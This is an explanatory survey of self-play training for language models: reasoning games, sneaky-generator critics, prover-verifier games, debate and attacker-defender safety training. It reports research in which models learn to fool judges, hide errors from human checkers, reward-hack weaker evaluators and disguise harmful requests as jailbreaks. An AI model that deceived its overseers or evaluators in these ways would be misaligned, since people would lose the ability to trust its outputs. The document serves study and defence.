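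Generated games need a reliable way to decide the winner. GPT-5 wrote the rules and, in a separate role, filled in the game-specific code. Fixed code assigned the rewards and controlled what each player could see. A model from a different family then programmed the same game from the written rules alone. Li and colleagues rejected the game if the two programs ever differed on a result.

The model first trained on games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself, then trained by playing against a copy of itself. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

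| Starting model | Before training | After learning from Qwen3-32B | After its own self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

The smaller Qwen model gained 17.0 points by learning from the larger one, but only 2.4 from its own self-play. The 17.0-point gain came from the larger model's written reasoning, not its moves. When Li and colleagues deleted the reasoning and kept the moves, the average dropped to 28.8, far below the untrained model's score.

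That gain did not require games either. Training on the same amount of Qwen3-32B's reasoning about logic, spatial and mathematics problems brought the smaller Qwen model to 60.8, compared with 60.6 for SPIRAL's three games and 62.5 for the larger collection. Mistral scored 5.8 points higher with these problems than with the games.

With the number of recorded games held fixed, raising the number of game families from 4 to 23 improved the average from 59.1 to 63.5. This experiment measured learning from Qwen3-32B's games, so it shows that varied examples help but gives little evidence about competition between two roles.

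Self-play on so many games needed a new baseline, because a running average for each version is unreliable when the model rarely plays that version. Li and colleagues combined the average result of the other games in the batch that had the same rules, size and role with a prediction based on those features. If the other four games averaged 0.5 and the prediction was 0.1, equal weights would give a baseline of 0.3. They then adjusted the advantage for the strength of each position. Self-play with this method raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 62.5 to 64.9. With SPIRAL's role baselines, the model reached only 62.7, and its scores later fell well below their starting point.

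### What a better player has learned

Reasoning tests cannot show whether the two roles have become independent. Dividing a problem into cases helps an attacker find a winning move and a defender rule one out. If training improves this skill in the shared weights, both roles get better and test scores rise, even if the roles still overlook the same things.

Testing a model against a different model is more informative than testing it against itself. Cheng and colleagues tested SPAG against GPT-4 on 168 words, and SPAG's average win rate rose with every round of self-play, so what it learned was useful against more than a copy of itself. But SPAG had begun by imitating GPT-4's games, so GPT-4 was not a fully held-out opponent.

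In Taboo, a zero-sum reward can also leave a gap in the model's knowledge uncorrected because both roles share it. Suppose the secret word is "gusset", a piece of cloth sewn into a seam, and the model doesn't know what it means. It cannot steer the conversation towards gussets as the attacker, and as the defender it will neither say the word by accident nor guess it. The game ends in a tie, both roles earn 0, and SPAG leaves the game out of its training data. An attacker that knew some dressmaking could have exposed the gap with one question about reinforcing a seam.

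## Sneaky generators, critics and debating copies

In mathematics, unlike in Taboo, a known final answer can reveal an error that neither role noticed. *SPC* (Self-Play Critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used such answers to train a *critic*, a model that judges whether the latest step of a solution is correct. Its opponent, a *sneaky generator*, rewrites correct steps as wrong ones.

Both roles began as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but trained separately, so they don't share weights. Each first trained on examples of its task. The generator's examples were 13,000 pairs of correct and incorrect steps from PRM800K, a dataset of human-labeled solutions, with GPT-4's explanations of how to turn one into the other. The critic's were 21,800 critiques that another model had written and GPT-4 had shortened. Chen and colleagues kept only the critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels.

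### One altered step

Suppose a bakery sells 14 boxes of 12 rolls on Monday and half as many boxes on Tuesday. How many rolls does it sell in all? The answer is 252. A third model, the *solver*, writes a correct solution that begins

$$14 \times 12 = 140 + 28 = 168.$$

The generator chooses a type of error, here a miscalculation, and changes the step to

$$14 \times 12 = 140 + 24 = 164.$$

To check that the change does damage, the solver finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step qualifies only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none of those from the altered step do. If the solver makes four attempts from each, for example, all four from 168 might reach the right answer, 252. From 164, two might add 84 rolls for Tuesday and get 248, while the other two add half of 164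 and get 246. The altered step would then qualify, since none of its completions reached 252.

The critic then reads the problem, the solution so far and the altered step. If it notices that 14 × 2 is 28, it earns 1 point and the generator loses 1. If it approves the step, the generator earns 1 point and the critic loses 1.

If one completion from 164 had recalculated the product and reached 252, the step would have failed the test, and the generator would have lost a point without the critic taking part. This penalty stops the generator from winning with harmless changes that the critic rightly approves. The critic also earns rewards for approving unaltered steps, at no loss to the generator, which stops it from winning by rejecting everything. The game is therefore zero-sum only when a damaging step reaches the critic.

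Chen and colleagues tested what happens without the penalty for harmless changes. With the penalty, the share of altered steps that defeated the solver rose from 21.5% to 33.6% over two rounds of training. Without it, the share was 12.1% after one round.

The generator trains on equal numbers of harmless changes, damaging changes that the critic caught, and damaging changes that it missed. Only the last kind earns a positive reward.

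### Where the critic's gains came from

The table shows the critic's accuracy on three sets of human-labeled steps. Half the steps in each set are correct, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 70.8% | 71.0% | 54.9% |
| After round 1 | 76.8% | 72.8% | 58.8% |
| After round 2 | 77.7% | 75.8% | 60.5% |

Most of the improvement on ProcessBench came in the first round, before opposed rewards could have changed the generator. Chen and colleagues recorded the first games between the two starting models before training either one on the results. The six-point gain therefore shows that practice on deliberately generated errors helps, but it doesn't show whether an adapting opponent helps further. The second round used an adapted generator and added 0.9, 3.0 and 1.7 points on the three tests, though those gains may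 be partly due to the training data, which roughly doubled.

The second round also required a careful choice of opponents. The new generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on their games cut the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues instead matched the new generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. They then retrained the original critic on the games from both rounds, which produced the 77.7% in the table. They suspect that the critic learns little from lopsided games, much as models stopped learning from the negotiation games once they all ended the same way.

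In another ablation, the critic wrote four critiques of each altered step, and Chen and colleagues paired right verdicts with wrong ones on the same step. Training on these pairs brought the score to 76.8%, compared with 75.0% without pairing. However, if the critic misjudges a step all four times, that step cannot form a pair.

The finished critic also helped other models. When it checked each step of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's solutions and the model retried the rejected steps, accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 78.0% to 83.0%. A majority vote over five complete solutions reached 82.0% without a critic.

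### Errors outside the five types

The generator chooses from five types of error: faulty logic, miscalculation, misread conditions, wrong rules or formulas, and a wrong approach. It learns these types before self-play, and the list stays in its prompt throughout. Reinforcement learning can change which type it chooses and how well it hides the error, but the critic will see other types of error only if the generator strays from its instructions.

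The five error types are broad, so the game's setup may restrict the errors more than the list does. Each error replaces one correct step and must make the final answer wrong. This excludes invalid arguments that still reach the right answer and mistakes that the solver sometimes corrects.

Chen and colleagues don't break their results down by type of error. The closest evidence comes from DeltaBench, which contains long solutions by reasoning models, whereas the critic trained on short ones. There, the share of wrong steps the critic caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, and its average score rose only because it approved 68.2% of the correct steps, up from 45.9%. On PRM800K, which also supplied the critic's training problems, the share of wrong steps caught rose slightly, from 74.2% to 76.9%.

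The drop on DeltaBench could come from unfamiliar errors or from an unfamiliar style of reasoning. To test this directly, researchers could remove one error type from the generator's list and measure whether self-play still makes the critic better at catching human-labeled errors of that type.

A misconception that both roles inherited from their starting model is harder to correct. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned that 1 is a prime number. If the generator changed a step to count 1 as prime, and this led the solver to a wrong answer, the critic would probably approve the step and the generator would earn its point. The known answer would expose an error that both roles accept. However, a generator with the same misconception is unlikely to choose this error when asked for a mistake. The error would appear only by chance, and the critic could learn to reject it only if one of its own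 critiques happened to reject it first.

### Helpful and sneaky provers in one model

The *prover-verifier game*, in which a prover tries to convince a less capable verifier, is a predecessor of SPC's sneaky generator. Anil and colleagues introduced the machine-learning version in 2021 and tried it on small yes-or-no problems. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied it to grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using models from the GPT-4 family. They wanted *legible* solutions, meaning ones that a person or a weaker model can easily check.

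A single prover plays a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its prompt, with the same weights for both. It earns a reward for convincing solutions, which must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The verifier is a separate, smaller model that learns from known answers to score correct solutions above wrong ones. In each round, a fresh verifier trains on solutions from all previous provers, and then a fresh prover trains against it.

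The prover's reward depends on how far a solution's score exceeds the average for its group. A solution at or below the average gets −1. For a solution above the average, the reward is the difference if the solution suits the prover's role, and minus the difference if it doesn't. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 1 and the first solution is 2 above it. If that solution is wrong, a prover in the sneaky role would get 2 for it, and one in the helpful role would get −2.

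Because the helpful and sneaky roles share one set of weights, training has to make the same convincing mistake more likely under one prompt and less likely under the other. The helpful role's accuracy rose during each round and then fell towards the end. Kirchner and colleagues mention the shared weights as a possible cause.

A verifier succeeds if it is both *complete*, meaning it accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions, and *sound*, meaning it rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold at an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover then responds as well as possible. The proof assumes the prover can use any strategy, but a trained prover finds only some of them.

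To test soundness in practice, they trained new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful one. Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool. Verifiers built with about 1% of the prover's computing power withstood every attack after the initial round, within a limit of 8,000 training steps. Those with 0.1% remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fourth round.

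A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, using one model for both roles gives the sneaky role an advantage. That advantage need not be decisive, since SPC's critic improved against a generator of the same size that started from the same model.

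The two roles can also make the verifier's job too easy. Under a different reward, which prioritized giving the kind of answer each role called for over being convincing, the helpful and sneaky solutions became so distinct in style that a very small classifier could tell them apart. Kirchner and colleagues think the verifier then learns to recognize each role's style instead of learning to find mistakes.

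### What legibility costs

Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only for correctness raised its accuracy, but the contractors judged its solutions more slowly and less reliably. After several rounds of the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover was more accurate than the starting model and just as legible, but less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. This gap in accuracy is known as the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

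The contractors also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions from later rounds, which would suggest that the sneaky role had learned to hide its errors from people as well. But in this pilot study the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the result.

As a remedy, Kim and Lee separate solving from explaining. They first train a solver for accuracy and freeze it. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it. In its faithful role the translator must keep the solver's answer, and in its sneaky role it must argue for a wrong one. If the solver's answer is wrong, the faithful translator must still keep it but loses reward for making it convincing.

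Kim and Lee started with Llama-2-7b-chat, which solved 9.6% of the test problems, and trained a solver that reached 57.0%. Accuracy was 56.9% after translation, while their reproduction of the original game reached 22.3%. They acknowledge that part of this gap may be because the model in the reproduction had to write a checkable solution without reasoning first. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

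One of their published samples shows how subtle a sneaky solution can become. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, so the correct total is 168. The final sneaky translator correctly calculates 3 × 42 = 126 but gives 126 as the answer, without adding yesterday's 42 books.

Other follow-ups change the players. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), *Self-Proving Models* (2025) trains a model to convince a fixed, hand-specified verifier, so the verifier cannot drift. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) replaces the sneaky player with noise added to the evidence. Adding noise takes less compute than using an opponent, but the noise isn't optimized to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

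### Two copies before a judge

In *debate*, two copies of one model argue for different answers in a zero-sum contest, and a person or a weaker model decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems whose work is hard to check.

The case for debate is that lying is a losing strategy if refutation works. When one copy makes a false claim, the other gains by pointing out the flaw. The judge only has to recognize the flaw once the opponent has explained it, rather than find it alone.

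*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested debate with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Two copies read a short story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, saw only their speeches and the passages they quoted. Each speech's reward depended on the judge's final confidence in the speaker's answer, so no one had to tell the debaters which answer was right. After two rounds of self-play training, the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher.

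Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation was responsible. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. The table gives the judge's accuracy across all stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Consultants for both answers, judged separately | 72% |
| Consultants for both answers, judged together | 75% |
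| A debate | 77% |

Most of the nine-point gain came from the judge seeing a case for each answer. Letting the speakers reply to each other added at most two points, and judgments were equally accurate when debates had a single round of speeches and no replies.

Opposition may also have discouraged tricks that worked only on one judge. The debaters' success with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their success with a different judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The trained debaters also quoted nearly twice as much of the story as they had before self-play.

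### When the critic wins by fooling the judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train the model that answers the questions. One set of weights from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class serves as both a generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which attacks the solution. A weaker, frozen model then votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If six votes favor the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

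Without a critic, the generator learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer and raised the generator's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap to that result without using those answers.

Part of the added stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator, so the same number of steps would change it less.

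The critic learned to exploit the judge despite the opposed reward. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. A limit of 150 words or less stopped this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless designers restrict them. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

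This happens because the critic earns a point for persuading the judge that a correct solution is wrong, just as it does for exposing a real mistake. In one prompt, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward still favored attacking them. SPC avoids this problem by rewarding the critic for approving correct steps.

### Errors that both copies accept

The argument from refutation has a further weakness when the debaters are copies. An opponent can expose a false claim only if it recognizes the claim as false. If it recognizes the error with probability $k$, and the judge accepts a sound objection with probability $j$, the judge catches the error with probability $kj$.

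Using copies helps against lies because a copy knows what the liar knows, so $k$ may be close to 1. If $k$ is 0.95 and $j$ is 0.8, the judge catches 76% of the lies. But if the first copy makes a claim because the model has learned something false, the second copy has probably learned it too. If $k$ is 0.05 for these errors, the judge catches only 4% of them. Strengthening the incentive to win doesn't give the second copy the missing knowledge.

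Suppose someone asks why old window panes are often thicker at the bottom. One copy answers that glass flows downwards over the centuries, which is a common myth. If the other copy has learned the same myth, it may criticize the wording or the lack of detail, but it won't explain that glassmakers once produced uneven panes.

Assigning the sides in advance can help. In the debates about short stories, one copy always had to defend the correct answer, even if the model would have chosen the other one. This works for multiple-choice questions because the question includes the correct answer, but for an open question one of the copies has to think of it.

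Copies can nevertheless catch many of each other's mistakes, because a model often fails on one attempt and succeeds on another. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without any debate training. In each of five pairings, one model played both proposer and critic on programming or logic problems, and a weaker model judged. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's answer.

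In three pairings, adding the critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Debate had no clear effect in the other two, where the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to report the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the formula, in which debate needs a critic that recognizes the error and a judge that can confirm it.

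Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference here either, so most of the benefit came from one independent criticism. A critic that accepts the same falsehood as the proposer cannot provide that criticism. Because the critic in these debates may agree with the proposer, the judge would then hear two speakers endorse the wrong answer, rather than the one it would hear in consultancy.

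## One model as attacker and defender in safety training

In safety training, a separate classifier usually decides who wins, so a harmful answer counts against the defender even when the model would have judged it acceptable. It is uncertain whether the attacker keeps finding new weaknesses and whether the defender learns anything more than to refuse.

### One turn of Self-RedTeam

Each turn of Self-RedTeam begins with a *seed*, a plainly worded request from the WildJailbreak dataset. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, and the other half only sound harmful, like a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

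The model first gets the attacker's role prompt, reasons privately, and rewrites the seed. It tries to make a harmful request look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious, without changing what the request asks for. The same model then takes the defender's role. It sees the rewritten request but not the attacker's reasoning, and it also reasons privately before answering. A classifier called WildGuard labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

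The defender has one point at stake for avoiding harm and another for refusing correctly. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's.

| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Harmless request** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The attacker does best by drawing out a harmful answer when the seed is harmful, and by making the defender refuse or answer harmfully when the seed is harmless. In the top row, a flat refusal scores higher than a safe answer that offers some related help, because only the refusal earns the second point.

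The bonuses for correct format and for keeping a harmful seed harmful, or a harmless one harmless, come on top of these scores.

Without harmless seeds, the table would have no bottom row, and the defender would earn 2 points every time by refusing everything. The attacker would also stop learning from the contest, because every rewrite would lose by the same amount. The attacker needs to rewrite harmless seeds as well, because if it disguised only the harmful ones, the defender could learn to refuse anything that looked disguised. Liu and colleagues therefore give the attacker half of each kind of seed and pass the other half to the defender unchanged, so the defender trains on equal numbers of plain and rewritten requests.

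### What training both roles adds

To find out which parts of the method matter, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in several ways. Some runs trained only the defender, and others trained both roles. Some also added supervised fine-tuning (SFT) during play, in which the model learned to imitate 30,000 ordinary examples whose answers the starting model had written.

The table shows how often the model responded harmfully to disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, how often it answered disguised harmless ones, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness.

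| Training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Both roles | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with SFT | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Both roles, with SFT | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Training both roles made the model much safer on this test, though it refused slightly more harmless requests. Adding the ordinary examples restored its general helpfulness but reduced the safety gain by 10 points. Self-play outperformed defender-only training by 24 points without those examples and by 13 points with them.

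The lead was smaller on other tests. With SFT in both cases, training both roles instead of the defender alone reduced harmful responses from 12.2% to 8.0% on WildGuardTest and from 8.4% to 6.4% on HarmBench's adversarial prompts. On DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts shared online, the rate was 10.4% for the defender alone and 10.6% for both roles. The lead was largest on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds.

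The comparison with defender-only training probably measures more than the benefit of an improving attacker. Liu and colleagues say that the defender-only runs used static attacks, but their description of the training data mentions only plain seed requests, which the attacker rewrites in the other runs. If the defender-only model never trained on disguised requests, that caused part of its disadvantage, and even a mediocre attacker would have reduced it.

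AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trains the attacker and defender as separate models. In one experiment, the attacker learned to produce the right format but not to get better at attacking. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender, harmful responses on WildJailbreak fell from 69.6% to 16.6% with this attacker, and to 8.5% with one that kept improving. Most of the reduction therefore didn't depend on the attacker improving.

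None of Self-RedTeam's ablations tests whether sharing weights between attacker and defender helps or hurts. They vary which roles receive training, and every ablation that trains both roles uses one set of weights for both.

Training both roles also made the attacks more varied. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics. When only the attacker trained, against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When both roles trained through self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. The effective number of tactics, measured with an index that gives little weight to rarely used ones, was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 for self-play. They attribute the difference to the defender adapting in self-play, which takes away the attacker's reward for repeating whatever worked before.

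But training the defender alongside the attacker was not enough by itself to make the attacks varied. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all the methods compared. Its defender still gave harmful responses to only 30.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts, close to the 27.2% for the version with private reasoning. At least on this test, varied attacks may therefore matter less to the defender than having an attacker to practice against.

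The defender may also have learned to exploit WildGuard's mistakes, since the same classifier supplied the rewards and scored several of the tests. Liu and colleagues retrained their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, but still scored it with WildGuard. Harmful responses on WildJailbreak fell further, from 48.9% to 44.1%. If the original gains had come from weaknesses only WildGuard has, the retrained model should have done worse. Both classifiers could still overlook the same kinds of harm.

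### Two rewards that always add up to one

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also use one model for both roles. The model receives one of 5,000 harmful goals, writes an attack, and then responds to it as the defender. An external judge gives the response a score $S$ from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for doing what the harmful goal asked. The rewards are

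$$r_{\text{att}} = \frac{S - 1}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{def}} = \frac{5 - S}{4}.$$

A score of 2 gives the attacker 0.25 and the defender 0.75. The two rewards always add up to 1, and Wang and colleagues claim that this stabilizes self-play and prevents degenerate solutions in which both objectives improve at once.

The second part of the claim holds for any two rewards with a fixed sum, but it rules out only accommodation. Because all the training goals are harmful, the defender can still earn the full reward by refusing everything.

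The main results don't show whether the zero-sum form stabilizes training. Six attack methods succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-7B between 39% and 95% of the time, and none succeeded more than 3% of the time after training. Wang and colleagues compare these figures with those of other defenses, which differ from theirs in much more than the reward. A direct test would repeat the same training with rewards that didn't add up to 1. Low attack success also doesn't show that the defender can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since a model that refuses everything would also have a low rate.

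The formula they give for the training objective raises a further problem. It has a single set of weights maximize the defender's reward plus $\lambda$ times the attacker's, where $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker's reward counts. Because the rewards add up to 1, the total is

$$\lambda\, r_{\text{att}} + r_{\text{def}} = \lambda + (1 - \lambda)\, r_{\text{def}}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the total reward is 1 whatever the model does. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the total rises only when the defender does better, so the model could raise it by writing weak attacks. The two roles compete only if training applies each role's reward to that role's text alone.

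Their other addition is a memory of past failures, which addresses the risk that a defender forgets old attacks while it learns to resist new ones. It stores the goals for which the attacker failed and the attacks that the defender failed to resist. The program then chooses which cases to replay by giving each one a priority:

$$\text{priority}_i = (1 - \bar r_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}.$$

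Here $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on case $i$, $n_i$ is how often the model has replayed it, $N$ is the number of stored cases, and $c$ sets how strongly the program favors cases the model has replayed less often. Suppose there are 100 cases and $c$ is 0.5. A case with a reward of 0.2 that the model has replayed nine times gets a priority of 1.14. A case with a reward of 0.5 that it has never replayed gets 1.57, so the model replays that one first. Once the model does well enough on a case, the program deletes it. If a later update made the model fail on that case again, the program would detect this only if self-play produced the same failure.

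### When gibberish counts as a win

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. In its method, AdvGame, a judge compares two responses to the same request. The judge prefers the response that complies more fully if the seed was harmless, and the better *deflection* if the seed was harmful. A deflection is a safe response that offers related information instead of complying.

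The defender fails on any request if it responds with gibberish, because gibberish is neither compliance nor a good deflection. If the attacker received the opposite of the defender's reward, it could therefore win by making the defender write gibberish. That may be easier than obtaining a harmful answer, and it would give the defender little practice at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

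AdvGame therefore swaps the two goals. The attacker earns its reward when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a harmless one, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. A rewrite that changes the seed's request ranks below any rewrite that preserves it.

A simplified version with scores instead of comparisons shows the difference. Suppose the seed is harmful, and a response earns 1 for deflecting well or for complying, depending on the role. The last column applies Self-RedTeam's rule with one point for each part, assuming its classifier labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal.

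| Response to a harmful request | AdvGame's defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame's attacker | Self-RedTeam's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with safe information | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

AdvGame's attacker gains only from a harmful answer, whereas the zero-sum attacker gains just as much from gibberish. In this version, the rewards of AdvGame's two roles add up to 1 if the response is intelligible and 0 if it is gibberish. The reward therefore combines competition and cooperation, but the roles share only an interest in intelligible responses, which doesn't make either one's job easier.

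Liu and colleagues could reply that the objection does not apply to their reward. Self-RedTeam's attacker earns 2 points for a harmful answer and none for gibberish, so the reward still favors eliciting a harmful answer. On a harmless request, gibberish would count as a harmless answer, and the attacker would lose 2 points. The defender also earns 2 points for refusing a harmful request but none for responding with gibberish.

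The objection still partly applies when the attacker cannot get a harmful answer, because gibberish is better for the attacker than a refusal. The reply also exposes a weakness on the defender's side, since nonsense would earn the defender as much as a helpful answer to a harmless request. Self-RedTeam relies heavily on the KL penalty and the ordinary training examples to keep its answers useful, given how far AlpacaEval scores fell without the examples.

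AdvGame's better safety scores do not settle the dispute, because AdvGame and Self-RedTeam also differ in their judges and in whether the roles share weights. Changing only AdvGame's judge, so that it scored responses one at a time instead of comparing them, raised harmful responses on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 30.8%.

### Narrow attacks from separate models

The same paper argues that sharing weights can bias the attacker's exploration and make its attacks less varied. But attacks also narrowed in several experiments where the attacker was a separate model, which suggests that sharing weights is not the main cause.

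Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained separate Qwen models as attacker and defender, updating them in alternation. The attacker came to rely on a narrow set of framings. They tried two ways to keep its word choice from becoming too predictable. One slightly increased the variety of attacks but was difficult to tune. The other stabilized the variety of words but didn't change the dominant strategy. Because an attacker can phrase one idea in many ways, they suggest rewarding new strategies instead. They suspect the narrow attacks explain why their defender remained weak on DAN prompts, 25.7% of which still drew a harmful response.

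In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured the narrowing over three training runs. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model attacked a smaller model from a different family, Phi-4-mini, and earned a reward only when an attack succeeded. Tava converted the attacks on each goal into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and took the average distance between them. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, this distance was 63%, 61% and 63% of its value before training. Part of the decline occurred because the attacks became longer, and longer texts tended to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the figures were 71%, 68% and 72%.

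These runs all trained both models, so they could not show whether the changing defender had caused the narrowing or slowed it. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared one run of each of three versions. The table gives the share of the original variety that remained.

| Defender | After 12 attacker updates | After 24 attacker updates |
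|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 49.6% | 51.9% |
| Trained | 89.1% | 55.2% |
| Trained, attacker learning at half speed | 99.5% | 70.5% |

After 12 updates, the results resembled Self-RedTeam's, and training the defender appeared to keep the attacks varied. After 24, most of that advantage was gone, so training the defender delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it. The length of the delay is uncertain because the first two runs already differed by 16 percentage points at the first defender update, though their settings had been identical until then. Self-RedTeam's training steps are not comparable with Tava's updates, so its attacks might also have become less varied in a longer run.

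Tava mainly suspects the reward, which depends on success and gives no credit for variety. Late in the run with a trained defender, attacks that began with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. If an attacker used two styles with these success rates equally often, its average would be 57%, so the better style would have an average advantage of 0.05 and the other −0.05. Once the better style made up 90% of attacks, the average would rise to 61%, and the advantages would become 0.01 and −0.09. Training would then mostly suppress the rarer style, even though it works more than half the time.

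A defender can reverse this process by learning to resist the common style until the rarer one succeeds more often. Tava's defender didn't do this. Just after a defender update, attacks that resembled earlier successes were 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks, compared with 13 points when the defender had not changed. Each update was short, and late in training the attacker succeeded about as often against the trained defender as against the frozen one. A defender that learned faster might have kept the attacks varied for longer.

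These findings weaken the case that shared weights cause attacks to become narrow. Separate attackers became narrow under an ordinary success reward, while Self-RedTeam's shared model produced varied attacks throughout Liu and colleagues' training. Sharing weights could still make narrowing worse, but comparing these studies cannot show by how much. Self-RedTeam's attacker also reasoned privately, worked on harmless seeds and earned a bonus for preserving the seed's intent, any of which could have affected the variety of its attacks.

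## Separate networks, adapters or role prompts

To measure the effect of sharing weights, researchers have to keep the task, rewards and training method the same and change only how many weights the two roles share.

SPIRAL and Self-RedTeam use one set of weights for both roles and change only the role prompt. Another design freezes the model and trains an adapter for each role. Bullwinkel and colleagues train an attacker and a defender this way, switching between them every ten steps. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) uses adapters for three roles: one proposes tasks for a web agent, one carries them out, and one tries to hijack the agent with planted instructions. SPC trains two separate copies of the same model, one as a sneaky generator and the other as a critic. Tava's experiments separate the roles further by using models from different families, with a Qwen attacker and a Phi defender.

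The table below shows the estimated training memory for a model with 7 billion parameters. The estimates are based on 16 bytes per trained parameter (a common figure for the Adam optimizer), 2 bytes per frozen parameter, and an assumed total of 80 million adapter parameters. They exclude the memory needed to process text.

| Design | What the roles share | Memory | Failure it can address |
|---|---|---|---|
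| One set of weights, two role prompts | All weights | 112 GB | Neither, without help from the reward or an outside check |
| One frozen model, an adapter for each role | The frozen weights | 15 GB | Leniency caused by the other role's updates |
| Two copies of one model | The starting weights | 224 GB | Leniency caused by the other role's updates |
| Two unrelated models | No weights, but perhaps much of their training data | 224 GB if both are this size | The same leniency, and blind spots that only one model has |

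Separate weights stop the writer's updates from making the judge more lenient as a side effect. But a judge with its own weights still learns to accept everything if it is rewarded for accepting answers.

Separate weights also don't remove blind spots that both roles inherited. Two adapters on one frozen model, or two copies of one model, start with the same knowledge. Further training can make them differ, but it won't necessarily correct a mistake they share. *Agon* (2026) trains two adapters to compete on reasoning problems and depends on their having different blind spots. It initializes and updates them differently, but describes the difference in blind spots as a hypothesis that it did not measure.

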